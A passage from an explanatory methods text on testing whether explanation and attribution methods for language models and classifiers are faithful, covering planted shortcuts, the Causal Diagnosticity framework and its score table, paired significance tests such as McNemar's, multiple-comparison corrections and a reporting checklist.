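*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the protocol over comparing scores with words that people mark, and later experiments have adopted the idea. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted a shortcut in film reviews and also examined negative reviews without it. In one of these, its attribution method gave the "10" in "Rating: 4/10" a score of 0.869. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier evidence that BERT models trained on such reviews largely ignore the rest of the text when it states a rating, so the method may have found a shortcut that was already in the reviews.

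Planted words test only whether a method detects something present. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) used pairs of texts that differ in one known change and scored attributions for sparse autoencoder features. The attributions identified inserted sentiment with an ROC-AUC of 0.792, but deleted sentiment with only 0.520, which is close to guessing. If a classifier labels a restaurant review "negative" because it contains no praise, an attribution method that passed the planted-word test might still miss the reason.

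### Pairs of true and false explanations

Inserted words provide a known answer for checking attributions, but written explanations need a different kind. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates one by changing the facts a language model relies on. Its framework, Causal Diagnosticity, modifies one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

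A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Its diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does so, with ties counted as half:

diagnosticity = (wins + ½ ties) / pairs

Random scores would give 0.50. The framework has four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies about cities and countries, counting the objects of one type in a list, and answering questions that take several steps of reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava tested six measures on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B:

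- Simulatability asks whether the explanation helps a smaller language model predict the answer.
- Early Answering cuts off the written reasoning after the first third, and Filler Tokens replaces it with dots. A larger fall in the probability of the answer counts as more faithful.
- Adding Mistakes inserts an error into the reasoning and looks for a similar fall.
- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, and a smaller fall counts as more faithful.
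- CC-SHAP compares the words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. It works for explanations written before or after the answer.

Each cell gives the result for Qwen and then for Gemma, rounded to two decimals.

| Measure | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
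| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before answer | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Early Answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
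| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |

Filler Tokens did best overall and was the only measure to beat 0.50 in every column for both models. Zaman and Srivastava write that no other measure significantly exceeded 0.50 on the multi-step questions, but CC-SHAP's 0.66 for Gemma seems to contradict this. With 200 questions, that score is about 4.5 standard errors above 0.50.

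The analogies column, which contains the table's highest score (0.94), is unreliable, as Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge. They checked their edits by testing whether the faithful explanation was more predictable to each edited model than the unfaithful one. For analogies, the faithful explanation was more predictable less than half the time, perhaps because the models had already learned the real capitals too well.

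The simulatability scores near 0.50 are weak evidence about tests in which observers predict answers to new questions. Both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so both help an observer predict it. A follow-up question such as "Is Rihanna a lawyer?" would distinguish the two explanations.

The success of Filler Tokens also calls for some caution. In the main experiments, the models received the false fact in their prompt and the faithful explanation repeats it, so a measure could do well by detecting agreement with the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava also edited the models' parameters directly for three of the tasks. The results differed significantly only for facts, where the edits worked much less well.

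Small scoring decisions can change the conclusion about a measure. In the first version of their paper, Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures, and simulatability scored 0.013 for Qwen on facts, compared with 0.501 in the published version. The two figures imply that about 98% of the pairs were ties. Filler Tokens rose from 0.280 to 0.893 for Gemma on the same task between the two versions. This may be because results depend heavily on whether a rise in probability counts the same as a fall, as Zaman and Srivastava note in the published version. In the first version, they had concluded that all the measures often failed to beat random scores.

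Researchers could build similar pairs for a review classifier by training one encoder to rely on "zig" and another on "zag". Both encoders would predict "negative" for a review that contains both words. An explanation that names "zig" should score higher than one that names "zag" for the first encoder, and lower for the second.

### When measures disagree

Even measures that pass such tests can disagree about the same explanations. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* examined written reasoning that one test had flagged as unfaithful because it didn't mention a planted hint. Much of that reasoning, more than half in some models, counted as faithful under other measures. Scores can also depend on details of the set-up, as the ICE win rates depended on how the researchers removed words. *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a post, reports the same sensitivity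 in scores for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers hold responsible for a task.

Combining label agreement and probability error into an average hides the disagreement between them. In Kumar and Ahuja's test, the explanation with random importances matched the label 97.5% of the time but got the probabilities badly wrong, with an error of 0.862. Subtracting the error from 1 gives 0.138, and averaging that with 0.975 gives 0.56, which makes the explanation look mediocre. The average also depends on arbitrary decisions about scale, and adding a second measure of label agreement would raise it without any change to the explanation.

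Zaman and Srivastava ranked methods by how many pairwise comparisons they won, which avoids the problem of scale. Such a ranking can still hide the fact that a measure works for one model and fails for another, and theirs includes the unreliable analogies.

It is more useful to find out why the measures disagree. They may measure different properties, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do when a review contains two words of praise. If they are meant to measure the same property, researchers can test both on a planted shortcut, using the same explained model, and drop any measure that fails. They can then read some of the texts on which the remaining measures differ and test those directly, for example by replacing a disputed word with several alternatives. If the disagreement remains, researchers should report the results separately and limit their claim to the measure they chose in advance.

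### How large a difference has to be

A reliable measure can still rank the wrong method higher by chance. Suppose researchers plant a shortcut in 500 restaurant reviews and record whether explanation methods A and B each rank it first. Both succeed or both fail on 440 reviews. Only A succeeds on 36 of the rest, and only B on the remaining 24. A therefore leads by 12 reviews out of 500, or 2.4 percentage points.

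The 440 reviews with the same result can't show which method is better. If the methods were equally good, each would win about 30 of the other 60. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

z = (36 − 24) / √(36 + 24) = 12 / 7.75 = 1.55

If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 12% of the time (p = 0.12), which is above the usual 5% threshold (z = 1.96). The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from −0.6 to +5.4 points. Because this range includes zero, the result is inconclusive, but it is not evidence that the methods are equal.

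With the same proportions on 2,000 reviews, A would win 144 and B 96:

z = (144 − 96) / √240 = 3.10

Now p is about 0.002, and the interval runs from 0.9 to 3.9 points. A is very probably better, but these data would not be enough to support a claim that it leads by at least 3 points. The researchers would need about 1,600 reviews to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 2.4 points.

A test for independent samples would waste information, because it ignores that both methods were tested on the same easy and difficult reviews. If A succeeded on 400 of the 500 reviews and B on 388, such a test would give a z of only 0.93. For scores other than success or failure, such as a fall in probability, researchers can test the average difference per review or use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, as Zaman and Srivastava did.

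All these calculations assume that the texts are independent. Five edited versions of the same review are not, so 500 texts from 100 reviews contain less information than 500 separate reviews. The researchers should average the scores for the versions of each review before running the test.

### Repeated runs and many comparisons

The explained model's answers may vary from run to run, and so may the results of a method that samples at random, such as LIME. Running the whole comparison several times shows how much the lead depends on this variation, but it doesn't add new reviews. Suppose five runs on the same 500 reviews gave a total of 180 wins for A and 120 for B. Treating these as 300 separate results would give z = 60 / √300 = 3.46, which looks conclusive only because each review was counted five times. Averaging the five results for each review first avoids this mistake. A claim about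 a training procedure, rather than one trained classifier, also requires retraining the classifier with different random seeds.

Trying many methods or settings also makes a false positive more likely. If 20 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The result on 2,000 reviews would just pass, but it would fail if the researchers had tried 30 comparisons. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 20, the next with 0.05 / 19 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails.

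When researchers correct for multiple comparisons, they have to count the settings they tried and dropped. They can avoid most of the correction by using one set of reviews to choose a setting, then making a single final comparison on new reviews.

### What to report

A reader can judge a comparison of explanation methods if the researchers state:

- the exact claim, the explained model and its version, and which decisions they made before seeing results;
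- how they chose the texts, and how they scored texts for which a method returned nothing;
- how they obtained the reference answer, including how they removed or replaced words;
- each method's settings, access to the model, number of queries, length of explanation and amount of tuning;
- the scores of random explanations, and the results on a planted shortcut or another known answer;
- every measure separately, including those that disagree;
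- the number of texts, the wins, losses and ties, and a confidence interval for the difference;
- the number of runs and training seeds, and how much the results varied between them;
- every comparison they tried, and how they corrected for the number.
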